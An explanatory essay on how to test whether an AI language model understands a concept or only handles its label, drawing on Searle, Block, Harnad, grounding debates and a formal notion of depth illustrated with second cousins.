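# How to test whether an AI system grasps a concept or only handles its label

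## What is the difference between knowing a concept's label and grasping the concept?

AI researchers often want to know whether a system understands a concept or has only learned to talk about it. This is hardest to tell with language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and reply in text. Because such a model learns from what people have written about a concept, we should expect it to write fluently about the concept whether or not it understands it.

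In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o, released in 2024, to explain an ABAB rhyme scheme, in which the first line rhymes with the third and the second with the fourth. The model explained it clearly and correctly, but when it had to write in the scheme, it produced words that do not rhyme. It even seemed to recognise afterwards that they did not. A person who could give that explanation would be unlikely to make that mistake. Teachers routinely infer from a pupil's good explanation that the pupil has a working grasp of the concept, and they are usually right to. Newer models may well manage the poem, but the case casts doubt on whether that inference holds in general.

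It helps to keep the word, the definition and the concept apart. "Haiku" is a word. "A poem of three lines with five, seven and five syllables" is a definition, which is to say more words. The concept, as Mancoridis and colleagues use the term, is a set of rules for sorting things. Someone who has it can go through any pile of poems and pick out the haikus, write a new one about a bus stop, or repair one that runs a syllable too long. (That Abraham Lincoln was born in 1809 is a fact and not a concept on this account, because it supplies no general rule.)

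A concept's label is the word or phrase for it, along with the stock sentences that usually accompany it, such as the textbook definition. A system has label-level understanding if it uses the label correctly without a working grasp of what the concept depends on. For example, whether a poem is a haiku depends on its syllables, so a person who doesn't know what a syllable is could recite the definition perfectly but couldn't use it to identify a haiku. A system with grounded understanding connects the concept to the things or simpler concepts it depends on, and uses those connections when it answers.

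Exams for people can be short, Mancoridis and colleagues explain, because people misunderstand concepts in few and regular ways. Someone who believes that a haiku's lines have five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a question or two will expose the mistake. An examiner who knows the common mistakes can write a short exam that anyone who makes them will fail. If a language model makes mistakes that no person does, a high mark on the same exam is much weaker evidence that it grasps the concept.

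### Names, rule books and passwords

This worry is older than language models. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained that researchers gave parts of their programs impressive names. A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND is begging the question, he wrote, in a passage quoted by Mitchell (2021) in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. He thought the researcher should instead call the loop G0034 and then try to convince anyone that it does some part of understanding. Programs of the period often stored knowledge as a network of named nodes, and one might record that happiness is a state of mind by linking HAPPINESS to STATE-OF-MIND. If STATE-OF-MIND is renamed G1073, the statement looks much less informative. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Truly Part of You*, renames every term, and nobody could tell from the resulting G1071(G1072, G1073) that the program concerned happiness.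 The English names had meaning only for the human reader. A tester can similarly take away the familiar word and see what the system can still do.

Mitchell applies the complaint to the tests themselves. The name "General Language Understanding Evaluation" encourages people to conclude that a program with a high score on that benchmark understands language, and headline writers drew that conclusion when programs outscored people on benchmarks of this sort. Programs can succeed on many of these benchmarks without the skill in the name by using shortcuts, which are statistical regularities in the test material that lead to right answers.

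The programs McDermott criticized fell well short of human performance. The philosopher John Searle asked what would follow if a program matched it. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he imagines being locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he cannot read, and rules in English that say which shapes to send out in response to which shapes coming in. He does not know that one batch is a story, another is a list of questions about it, and the shapes he sends out are the answers. With good enough rules, those answers would be indistinguishable from a native speaker's, but he would still not know that the story was about a man and a burnt hamburger.

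Some AI researchers replied that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rule book and scratch paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese. Philosophers still disagree about whether this answer works. Testing needs only the modest part of Searle's argument, that perfect answers do not reveal how a system arrived at them. His own conclusion is far stronger: "I can have any formal program you like, but I still understand nothing." If he is right, even a complete examination of a program could not show understanding in his sense. Tests on language models address the narrower questions of how far a system's command of a concept reaches and what inside the system produces it.

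A year after Searle, Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, made the modest part of the argument exact by describing a machine that only looks things up. Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a large and patient team could in principle list all those in which one party always replies sensibly. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. The judge answers, the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three lines, and this continues until the hour is up. Every reply makes sense, but Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because whatever intelligence it shows belongs to the people who wrote the list. He compares it to a chess player who takes on two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other.

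Nobody could build this machine. Block has an objector roughly estimate that there are 10<sup>15</sup> meaningful twenty-word sentences and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them. That makes 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine need only be logically possible, since he is challenging the definition of intelligence as simply the capacity to respond sensibly. The count is reassuring for someone who tests real systems, because no real system can have stored a reply to everything, so questions far from anything it has met are informative. But Block also suggests that a machine built to do only as well as most people might combine a smaller store of conversations with a bag of tricks, and that mixture is a more realistic worry for a tester than a pure lookup table.

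Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends in part on how the system produces it. A later reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, disputes this and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes. If Block is right, some failures of understanding may never show in a system's answers, so a tester has to examine its inner workings. If the reply is right, sufficiently thorough tests of behaviour should be enough. Even a tester who looks inside need not look for a copy of the human mind. Block imagines Martians who contribute to our journals although their minds work on quite different principles, and he does not hesitate to call them intelligent. In his view, the lookup machine lacks intelligence because of the particular way it works, not because it is unlike us.

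In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad drew a different problem from Searle's room, which he called the symbol grounding problem. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese would find each unknown word defined by other unknown words, and could keep looking them up forever. A definition conveys meaning only to a reader who already understands the words in it. Harnad argued that the chain of definitions must end in the capacity to perceive and act on the things that words refer to. Whether a system that has only text can refer to the world at all is a separate dispute. The dictionary example also shows a problem with testing a system by asking for definitions. A correct definition is good evidence that the system grasps a concept only if it understands the words in the definition, and asking it to define those words raises the same question again.

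People get into the same position at school. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Guessing the Teacher's Password*, describes a teacher who asks why a metal plate beside a radiator is warmer on the side facing away from the heat. A student answers "because of heat conduction", a phrase the teacher has used that term. But conduction gives no reason to expect the far side to be warmer. The student has offered a password, a phrase that teachers tend to reward, and would probably have given the same answer if the near side had been warmer. Yudkowsky's remedy is to ask for predictions. A student who measures the temperature at a few points on the plate and uses the heat equation to predict the next reading has connected the phrase to how heat behaves in the plate.

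In *Understanding your understanding*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, SilasBarta (2010) places the password at level 0 of a scale of understanding. At that level a person has the labels, but no outcome would surprise them. One reader illustrated the scale with the sound of a racing car, which is high as the car approaches and low as it leaves. The level 0 answer is "That's because of the Doppler effect." A better answer explains that the car catches up with its own sound waves and so shortens them, which raises the pitch. Both answers are true, and a marker might well accept either. A questioner can distinguish the two levels by reversing the facts and asking why the car sounds low as it approaches. Someone who has only the label can say "the Doppler effect" again, but someone who can work out the effect will suspect a mistake in the question.

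Yudkowsky's other essay, *Truly Part of You*, proposes a harder check: if you forgot a piece of knowledge, could you work it out again from the rest of what you know? A program that has stored "seven plus six is thirteen" as a bare fact could not, so somebody would have to type it in again.

### What happens inside a language model

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, often dozens. Each layer recalculates the list for every token, drawing partly on earlier tokens, so the numbers for "bank" differ after "river" and after "savings". The numbers at any point are the model's activations. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

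Training sets the model's parameters, the numbers that govern these calculations. In next-token training, developers give the model a passage, have it predict each next token, and adjust the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that came next in the passage. They repeat this over an enormous amount of text. They usually then train the model further, for instance to follow instructions.

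In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue that next-token training determines what a model has to achieve, but not how it achieves it. They are responding to a deflationary view on which a model only tracks which words tend to follow which, making it a more flexible version of Block's machine. Models do recite memorised passages and rely on shallow correlations, but researchers have also found features inside them. A feature is a pattern of internal activity, often a direction in activation space (roughly, a particular combination of the numbers the model computes internally), that stands for some property or thing.

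In 2024, researchers at the AI company Anthropic found a feature in their model Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the input named the Golden Gate Bridge, described it, referred to it in another language or showed a picture of it. When the researchers set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. A table of word counts has no part that works like this feature. Beckmann and Queloz recommend asking which mechanism a model uses for a given task, since the same model contains both crude and sophisticated ones. They do not conclude that language models understand things in general, and a verdict about one concept does not automatically apply to another.

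### Testing from outside and from inside

In a behavioural test, the tester examines only a model's inputs and outputs. The tester asks for a poem, a classification or a prediction about an unfamiliar case, and marks the reply. Exams and benchmarks are behavioural tests. Anyone who can use a model can run one, and it measures what the model does, which is what users care about. Its weakness, as Block pointed out, is that very different processes can give the same answers to the questions the tester happened to ask.

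A structural test examines or alters the system's internal states, for example by forcing up the bridge feature, to find out what the system represents and what depends on those representations. Such tests need access to the activations, which outsiders often lack for commercial models. The results also need interpretation. For example, a model may contain a pattern that tracks syllables but not use it when writing a haiku.

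The difference between knowing a concept's label and grasping the concept matters most to someone who has to rely on an answer in a new case. In *Truly Part of You*, a shepherd counts sheep by dropping a pebble into a bucket for each one that leaves the fold and taking a pebble out for each one that returns. An apprentice who has learned this by rote does as well as the shepherd on ordinary days. But when an extra pebble falls into the bucket, the apprentice doesn't know what to do, having never understood why the system works.

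Most exams sample ordinary cases. As Mancoridis and colleagues note, a model that scores 95 per cent on a random selection of exam questions should score about 95 per cent on another selection from the same source, but the score can't be used to predict performance on other tasks unless the model's misunderstandings resemble human ones. A doctor who describes an unusual patient to a model is giving it a different kind of task from the exam, so it matters in practice whether the model works from what the diagnosis depends on or from the sentences that usually go with its name.

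## What would grounded understanding at a given depth require?

Philosophers have studied what it takes to connect a concept to the things it depends on, mostly by comparing someone who understands why something happened with someone who has only been told what caused it.

### Understanding as a grasp of dependencies

In a case devised by the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a family comes home to find that their house has burned down. The young son asks the fire chief why, and the chief blames faulty wiring. Pritchard thinks the boy now knows why the house burned down but does not understand why, since he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire. Grimm replies in *Understanding as Knowledge of Causes* that there are two ways to know a cause. The boy might just accept what the chief says and repeat it to his friends, or he might see how the wiring bears on the fire and so realise that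 the house would still be standing if the wiring had been sound. Grimm credits a boy who realises this with some understanding of the fire, although the chief has much more.

Grimm treats the difference between the boy and the chief as one of degree. When he chops onions and his eyes water, he thinks he understands why, because he knows that the cause is the onions and not the time of day or the colour of his shirt. A chemist who knows that chopping releases certain sulphur compounds understands more, and can predict that another vegetable with the same compounds would also make Grimm's eyes water and that an onion without them would not. But if only the chemist's answer counted as understanding, someone could then demand the physics beneath the chemistry, and most of the understanding that people credit each other with would no longer count. Anyone setting a standard for understanding therefore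 has to state how deep an explanation it requires.

The philosopher James Woodward calls questions about such changes "what if things had been different?" questions. Alison Hills gives a moral example. Suppose someone accepts, on a reliable authority's word, that eating meat is wrong because animals suffer under modern farming. This person may have no answer if you ask about fish, or about animals that live in better conditions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Understanding* (2021), Hills thinks that a person who understands has "cognitive control" over the link between a claim and the reason for it, and can draw new inferences from it. Other philosophers doubt that this ability is special to understanding. Emily Sullivan points out that even knowing that a traffic light is red requires being able to get the colour right when it changes. Both sides expect a person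 who understands to cope with changed cases, so a tester need not settle the dispute.

The dependence need not be causal. When Socrates died, his wife Xanthippe became a widow, and she would have become one at that moment however far away she was. Her widowhood depended on his death, even though his death did not act on her. Grimm, who takes this example from Jaegwon Kim, is willing to speak of knowledge of dependencies instead of knowledge of causes. Many of the concepts a tester might choose depend on others in this way. For instance, whether two people are cousins depends on who their parents are.

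Dellsén argues in *Beyond Explanation* that to understand something is to grasp a good enough model of what it depends on and what depends on it. A model can get a dependency wrong or leave one out, so he grades it on accuracy and comprehensiveness, and a person's understanding improves with both. How good the model must be varies with context. For example, a physician, a psychologist and an ecologist who want to understand human mating need to get different dependencies right.

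A good model also records what does not depend on what. Galileo improved our understanding of falling bodies by showing that their acceleration does not depend on their mass. Similarly, someone who thinks that second cousins must be close in age has added a dependency that isn't there, and will wrongly conclude that a baby and a pensioner can't be second cousins.

One could picture Dellsén's model as a diagram with arrows between concepts. Linnemann and Michels (2026), in *Scientific understanding as dependency-grasping*, object that such a diagram can leave out too much. Their example is a pair of equations that ecologists use for a predator and its prey, such as lynx and hares. A diagram could show that the growth of each population depends on the other, but not the cycle that the equations describe, in which the lynx multiply after every rise in the number of hares. They suggest richer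 models, which also record how a change in one quantity alters another. For the same reason, a dependency graph is useful for testing only if each arrow comes with a statement of how the dependency works. A pupil who knows only that being a second cousin has something to do with great-grandparents might think that second cousins are people whose great-grandparents are still alive.

### What a machine would need

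Dellsén uses "grasp" as a placeholder for whatever relation holds between a mind and its models, which gives little help in examining a machine. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, replaces it with three conditions that do not assume a human mind. The system must contain an internal model that tracks real regularities in what it is supposed to understand. Stable links must connect the parts of that model to the things they are about. And the system must be able to use the model to make reliable predictions.

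The condition about regularities rules out memorisation. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Freeborn counts a pattern as real only if someone could describe it more briefly than by listing all the data, and could use the description to predict. In symbols, a hypothesis H captures structure in data D only if

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D),

where L is the length of the shortest description. The left side is the length of the hypothesis plus the length of whatever remains to be said about the data once we have it. For example, a list of all the pairs of second cousins in a country would be enormous. Given a record of who everyone's parents are, a rule of one sentence generates the whole list. Brevity is not enough, however. An image classifier might identify cows by the grass behind them, which is a compact rule and works on most photographs, but whether an animal is a cow does not depend on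 the grass.

Freeborn calls the links between the model and its subject bridge principles. The old programs that Drew McDermott criticised had no adequate bridge principles of their own. In a neural network, the links include the routines that turn a situation into numbers and those that turn the resulting numbers into an answer. Freeborn counts them as part of the system only if its builders have fixed them in advance and they run automatically. Otherwise, the machine could be credited with interpretation that a human did.

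The condition about prediction has a similar restriction. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that learns to read a property from a model's internal activity. If the probe recovers the right answer, Freeborn accepts this as evidence that the model carries the information. But this doesn't count as the model deriving the answer, because the probe is not part of the system that people use.

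These conditions are deliberately modest. They do not require the system to be conscious or to represent causes, and Freeborn thinks that deep learning systems often meet them, though in a fragmented way. Freeborn's examples come mainly from areas such as geometry, algebra and games, where it is fairly clear what the model is about. For a language model, one would first have to ask whether it understands language, and then whether that gives it an understanding of the world. The two questions need different evidence.

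One reason to ask for both an internal model and good predictions is that the two criteria can favour different systems. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of measurements, while EQUATION computes d = ½gt², which ignores air resistance. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent of the answers right and EQUATION gets 76. A scientist who thinks understanding is a matter of performance will prefer LOOK-UP, at least on this test, but one who thinks it is a matter of having the right internal model will prefer EQUATION, because it represents how distance depends on time.

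Each view has trouble with some cases. If brain scans showed that a student's brain encoded Newton's law of gravitation, but the student kept misapplying it, we would hesitate to say the student understood it. On the other hand, a tester can observe only a finite number of answers and has to decide what ability they are evidence of. A question about a time missing from the table would expose LOOK-UP, but only if the tester happened to ask it. Chen and colleagues do not choose between the views, and they allow for combinations of them. Grounded understanding combines them, since it requires both the connections and their use.

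### Counting the steps

Freeborn illustrates deeper understanding with the planets. Tycho Brahe had excellent tables of their positions. Johannes Kepler could derive the positions from ellipses, Isaac Newton could derive the ellipses from an inverse-square law of attraction, and Carl Friedrich Gauss could relate that law to a field spreading evenly from a point in three-dimensional space. Each of the last three explained something his predecessor had taken as given. To say how deep a test goes, we need a way to count such steps.

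Taşkesen (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of Understanding*, offers suitable machinery. It models teaching and learning, and although its abstract learner could be a neural network, Taşkesen did not build it as a test of networks. A learner in this theory has three parts. There is a set C of concepts, a set A of base concepts that the learner understands without any prerequisites, and a set E of rules. Each rule pairs a finite set S of prerequisites with one concept c, and means that a learner who has everything in S is ready for c. If K is the set of concepts that the learner has so far, an operator Φ adds whatever the rules unlock:

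Φ(K) = K ∪ {c : there is a rule (S, c) in E with S ⊆ K}

If we start from the base concepts and apply Φ until nothing new appears, we get everything the learner could reach in principle. Taşkesen calls this the understanding horizon.

Take "second cousin" as an example. The only base concept is "parent", and there are three rules:

- {parent} ⇒ grandparent. A grandparent is a parent's parent.
- {parent, grandparent} ⇒ great-grandparent. A great-grandparent is a grandparent's parent.
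- {grandparent, great-grandparent} ⇒ second cousin. Two people are second cousins if they have a great-grandparent in common but no grandparent in common, so that their nearest shared ancestors are great-grandparents.

Applying Φ to {parent} adds "grandparent". The rule for "second cousin" can't be used yet, because it also needs "great-grandparent". A second application adds "great-grandparent", a third adds "second cousin", and a fourth adds nothing. In Taşkesen's model of teaching, a lesson conveys at most one new concept, and a lesson on a concept whose prerequisites are missing is noise to the learner. With these rules, a pupil who starts with "parent" needs at least three lessons to reach "second cousin", however good the teacher is.

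The following working definition of depth adapts this formalism but is not Taşkesen's own. A tester chooses the base concepts and the rules, then sorts the concepts into layers by how many applications of Φ it takes to reach them. For example, "parent" is in layer 0 and "second cousin" is in layer 3. A test at depth 1 requires the system to represent and use the rule for the target concept, but lets it take the prerequisites as given. Each further level of depth also requires the rules for the prerequisites one layer down.

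Suppose Rosa and Otto have two children, Carl and Dora. Carl has a daughter, Edith, who has a daughter, Ada. Dora has a son, Frank, who has a son, Ben. These people have no other family ties to one another. Ada and Ben are second cousins.

At depth 1, the tester lists Ada's and Ben's grandparents and great-grandparents under those headings and asks whether the two are second cousins. The system has to detect that Rosa and Otto are on both lists of great-grandparents and that nobody is on both lists of grandparents. This doesn't require understanding what a great-grandparent is. If the tester replaced the two headings with nonsense words and explained the rule in those words, the task would be the same.

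At depth 2, the tester lists each person's grandparents and the parents of those grandparents, and the system has to work out that these parents are great-grandparents. At depth 3, the tester supplies only the facts about who is whose parent, and the system has to work out every other relationship. The tester can then ask more probing questions, such as how Ada and Ben would be related if Edith were Dora's daughter instead of Carl's. They would share a grandparent, Dora, and so be first cousins. The change doesn't directly involve Ada or Ben, so unless the system guesses or has seen the case before, it has to follow the consequences up and down the tree to answer correctly. The tester should invent the names, because a model may have memorised how the members of a famous royal family are related.

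Even at depth 3, correct answers are only indirect evidence that the system represents the dependencies, though they are better evidence if the families are unfamiliar and varied.

The tester has to check accuracy as well as depth, because Taşkesen deliberately leaves truth out of the theory, so a "concept" may be a widespread misconception. For example, many people believe that a second cousin is the child of one's first cousin, but that child is a first cousin once removed. Someone with this belief may have connected the term to "parent" through several steps, all sound except the last, and would still be wrong about Ada and Ben. Depth also doesn't measure the order in which people learn concepts, which can differ from the order in which the concepts depend on one another. A child may meet a second cousin at a wedding, and correctly call that person a second cousin, long before anyone explains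 great-grandparents.

The formalism does capture Yudkowsky's check of whether you could work out forgotten knowledge again. If we delete "second cousin" from a learner who still has the other concepts and the rule, one application of Φ makes it available again.

Depth, meaning how many layers of connections a test covers, also differs from the three tiers of understanding that Beckmann and Queloz distinguish in language models, which describe what kind of thing a model connects. In their scheme, a model has conceptual understanding if one internal feature unites the many ways of describing a thing. It has state-of-the-world understanding if it connects such features into facts, and principled understanding if it has a compact mechanism that generates the facts, so it doesn't have to memorise them. A model could recognise "second cousin" in forty languages and store the fact that Ada and Ben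 are second cousins without being able to work out the relationship in a new family.

### Different routes to the same concept

Taşkesen gives two learners the same four concepts: counting, addition, spatial arrays (objects in rows and columns) and multiplication. Both start with counting. The first learns addition from counting, then arrays through repeated addition, and combines addition with arrays to reach multiplication. The second starts with spatial arrangements as well, learns arrays from counting and addition from combining arrays, and then reaches multiplication by the same final rule. Both can learn all four concepts, but they need different lessons. A lesson on arrays would help the second learner at the start, but the first couldn't understand it before learning addition. An examiner who insisted that everyone must understand addition before arrays would fail the second learner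 despite that learner's good grasp of the subject.

"Second cousin" also has more than one sound graph. We can define it through siblings and first cousins. Siblings share a parent, first cousins have parents who are siblings, and second cousins have parents who are first cousins. In our family, Carl and Dora are siblings, so Edith and Frank are first cousins and Ada and Ben are second cousins. This route also takes three applications of Φ from "parent", but it never uses "great-grandparent". So a researcher who finds no representation of great-grandparents in a network has not shown that the network lacks the concept of a second cousin.

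The number of steps can differ too. Someone who can count generations might define *n*th cousins as people whose nearest shared ancestors are *n* + 1 generations above them both. This definition takes two steps, one from "parent" and counting to "ancestor *n* generations back", and another from there to every degree of cousin. A system that worked this way would have fewer layers than the graph above but could handle seventh cousins as well, so it should not get a lower mark. "Depth 3" therefore has to mean depth 3 on a particular graph, and the tester should accept any other graph that gives the right answers from the same basic facts.

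A tester can accept different routes without accepting mistakes. The belief that a first cousin's child is a second cousin sounds much like the sideways definition, but that definition requires a parent of one person to be a first cousin of a parent of the other. The mistaken version would make Ada and Frank second cousins, because Ada is the child of Frank's first cousin Edith. A single well-chosen family is enough to tell the two definitions apart.

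### Where the definitions stop

"Parent" was a base concept in this example only because the tester chose it. Asking what a parent is would start the regress that Stevan Harnad illustrated with the Chinese dictionary. Harnad and his colleagues later studied how much of a real dictionary would have to get its meaning from somewhere other than definitions.

*The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues, 2016) tremore dictionaries as graphs, with a link from each word to every word it helps to define. Repeatedly removing the words that defined no other remaining words left a kernel of about a tenth of the dictionary. The smallest set of words from which one could define all the rest was even smaller, at about one per cent of the dictionary.

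We can describe such a set with Taşkesen's operator Φ by treating each definition as a rule whose prerequisites are the defining words. If a dictionary defines a parent as a mother or father, and a father as a male parent, a learner who knows neither "parent" nor "father" can't learn either word from these definitions, however often we apply Φ. But if "parent" is a base concept and the learner knows "male", the learner can derive "father". A grounding set is a set of base concepts from which Φ eventually reaches every word in the dictionary.

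If a person learned the words in one such set through the senses, definitions could in principle supply the rest. So only a fairly small part of the vocabulary may need direct contact with things. But the study does not identify a special list of primitive concepts, because every dictionary has a huge number of smallest sets. Dictionary writers also assume that their readers already know a great deal, so a definition may omit common knowledge that the concept depends on.

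Definitions may not be enough to teach every concept. Taşkesen discusses a learner, blind from birth, who wants to know what purple looks like. The learner may know that purple lies between blue and red in some systems of classification, which objects sighted people call purple, and which range of wavelengths they associate with the colour. If no rule lets the learner derive the visual experience from these facts, further lessons will not help. The learner could still pass a demanding test on how purple relates to other colours, so a tester needs to specify whether the test is for the visual concept.

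In most tests, the tester need only state where the questions stop and check the concepts at that point separately. In the family example, the tester could ask whether a guardian, a teacher or an adoptive mother is a parent. Genealogists and geneticists may disagree about adoption, and each answer leads to a different set of second cousins, so the tester has to say which answer the test uses.

### How much do people understand?

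A standard for machines would be suspect if it implied that people understand almost nothing. The philosopher Hilary Putnam admitted in 1975 that he could not tell an elm from a beech and that his idea of each was the same. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he belonged to a community in which some people could tell the trees apart, and he was willing to defer to them. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labour. Most of us rely on it when we talk about gold, viruses and the parts of a car engine.

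By the standard set out here, Putnam had little more than label-level understanding of elms, which seems right. He could refer to elms, pass on news about them and ask a botanist a sensible question, but nobody should have relied on him to choose which tree to cut down. A system may likewise be able to talk about a thing without understanding it to a stated depth.

Deference also affects what we count as the system. Putnam could identify elms reliably with a botanist beside him. Chen and colleagues distinguish a trained model from the same model with access to tools or the internet. If a model looks up "second cousin" and follows the definition it finds, a good result may reflect the model and its search engine together. To test the model alone, a tester has to remove the search engine.

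In 1979 Tyler Burge described a man who knows a good deal about arthritis, including that he has had it for years in his wrists and fingers and that it is more common in older people. He tells his doctor that the arthritis has spread to his thigh. The doctor explains that this is impossible because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, and the man accepts the correction. Burge argues that the man had beliefs about arthritis all along, including a false one. If he had been using a different concept that also covered thighs, he would not have been wrong.

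The man partly understands arthritis. He gets many cases right, but he is mistaken about something the concept depends on, so he will be wrong about every ailment outside the joints. A test at depth 1 should reveal this mistake without leading anyone to conclude that he has no idea what arthritis is. The test could also check what he does after the doctor corrects him. If he has understood the correction, he should now doubt that a friend's aching calf muscle could be arthritis, although the doctor never mentioned calves. Agreement with the doctor is weaker evidence, because a patient might agree just to be polite.

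People also misjudge how deep their understanding goes. In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked participants to rate how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and helicopters, and then to write out, step by step, how some of them work. When the participants rated themselves again, their ratings fell. The drop was smaller for procedures, film plots and facts such as the names of capital cities, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain it. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Keil's later work, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, includes bicycle pedals among the things people wrongly think they can explain.

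Asking people how well they understand something is therefore a poor substitute for testing them, and there is no obvious reason to trust a language model's self-assessment more. The finding also complicates comparisons between people and machines. If a model can say that a toilet flushes when you press the handle but can't explain what the siphon does, many people would do no better. To find out whether the model understands less than they do, a tester would have to ask both the same questions at the same depth.

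## Does grounding require contact with the world?

Hilary Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but he had seen trees. A language model trained only on text has had no direct contact with the things its words are about. Philosophers disagree about whether such a model can refer to elms, and psychologists and AI researchers have tried to measure what it lacks without that contact.

### Five meanings of "grounding"

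Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, update Stevan Harnad's symbol grounding problem for language models, which compute with vectors (lists of numbers) instead of symbols. They ask how a vector inside a model could be about something in the world, whatever human readers take the model's output to mean. People who discuss this question use "grounding" for at least five different things:

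- Referential grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about. The word "Paris" and a map of Paris are both connected to the city in this way.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to representations of perception and movement, such as "football" to the sight of a pitch and the action of kicking.
- Relational grounding connects a word to other words, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried" and "male".
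- Communicative grounding is the work two speakers do to make sure they mean the same thing.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to a store of information. The 1970s program MYCIN, for example, diagnosed blood infections by searching a collection of medical facts and rules.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think referential grounding is the central kind, because the other kinds only connect representations to more representations. A memory of kicking a ball is itself a representation, so linking the word "football" to it doesn't explain how the memory came to be about footballs. Similarly, when two speakers agree on what a word means, their agreement connects the word to the world only if their thoughts are already about something.

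### The octopus

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system can't learn meaning from text alone, because text gives it only form. They define form as anything observable about language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate.

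"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English-speaking castaways on neighbouring islands send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts sending replies itself. Its replies may look sensible, but the octopus has never seen a coconut and may not even realise that the signals stand for anything. The castaway who reads the replies seems to supply all the meaning.

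Bender and Koller expected the octopus's replies to fail eventually, for example if a castaway asked how to build a coconut catapult. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that language models often answer such questions plausibly, so in their version the castaways might never notice the octopus. The argument then no longer predicts any failure in the messages, so no test by telegraph could settle it. But a castaway could still learn something by handing the octopus a coconut and a stick and asking which was which.

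### How training could supply reference

Coelho Mollo and Millière reply with a theory of representation that philosophers developed for animals and people. An internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected it for doing so. Smoke carries information about fire, but nothing selected it for that, so it can't misrepresent fire. Evolution preserved some neurons in the visual cortex because they respond to edges. Detecting edges is therefore their function, and a neuron that fires when there is no edge has misrepresented the scene.

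Language models could get information about the world indirectly, from the writing of people who see it and act in it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they have heard or read about it.

The selection could come from the training that follows next-token prediction. Developers often ask people to rank a model's answers, train a second model to predict the rankings, and adjust the first model so that its answers score well. Since truth is one of the standards for ranking, an internal state that helps the model give true answers about uranium is likely to survive this process. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such a state has the function of carrying information about uranium, and can fail at it. But people can only reward answers that seem true to them, so training may also favour states that track what they find convincing.

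In a 2026 post about the published paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that next-token training alone is sometimes enough for grounding. Their most plausible cases are formal domains, such as board games. A model that learns only to predict legal moves may develop internal states that track the positions of the pieces, because tracking them improves its predictions.

Harnad has not accepted this solution. He agrees that people can learn about things indirectly, through words that describe other people's experience, but he thinks they can do so only because they have connected enough of those words to their own experience. Someone who has never seen uranium, for example, has probably handled metal and felt something heavy. In his view, a model with no direct connection for any word would be like someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary. The dispute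 is therefore about whether every link to the world can be second-hand.

A reader who commented on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post raised a different objection. Engineers also tune the internal states of a simple automatic controller, such as one that keeps an oven at a set temperature, so that it behaves successfully. If that is enough for representation, then even very simple devices have representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière can accept much of this, since they explicitly do not claim that a system with referential grounding understands anything. For example, a model could have a state that is about second cousins and still misidentify most of them.

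### Bodies and senses

If this theory is right, a text-only model can have referential grounding without a body or senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue that adding a body and senses would not guarantee grounding. They imagine a brain implant, the sensorigraph, that records everything a person perceives and does from birth, and a network trained on millions of these recordings to predict the next few seconds. The network would link the word "football" to sights, sounds and movements, but it would still be predicting recordings of other people's lives, much as a language model predicts their writing. It would differ from a language model in degree, because the recordings contain far more information about the world than text does, and this may make it more capable.

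The same reasoning applies to real systems. Grounding depends on whether training selected the model's states because they carry information that leads to success. A model that accepts images may represent only patterns of pixels, and attaching a language model to a robot that carries out its commands doesn't change what the model's words refer to. Coelho Mollo and Millière find newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, more interesting because their training connects what the robot sees, what it does and whether it succeeds.

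### Meaning as a role among other concepts

In 2022, the cognitive scientist Steven Piantadosi and the AI researcher Felix Hill instead replied that a concept gets its meaning from how it relates to the other concepts in the same mind or model. On this view, the octopus might understand something about coconuts by tracking how they relate to trees, milk and catapults. Piantadosi and Hill add that we can't determine from a model's design and training data whether it has such meanings. We would have to examine how its internal states relate to one another.

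Coelho Mollo and Millière object that indefinitely many networks of concepts are coherent, so something besides coherence must explain why a system has one that fits our world. Suppose someone learns "left" and "right" over the telephone and swaps them. They can still say correctly that the two are opposites, and that turning left twice leaves you facing backwards. The mistake shows only when they are asked to raise their left or right hand. The teacher could explain that the heart is slightly to the left, but this helps only if the learner can locate their own heart.

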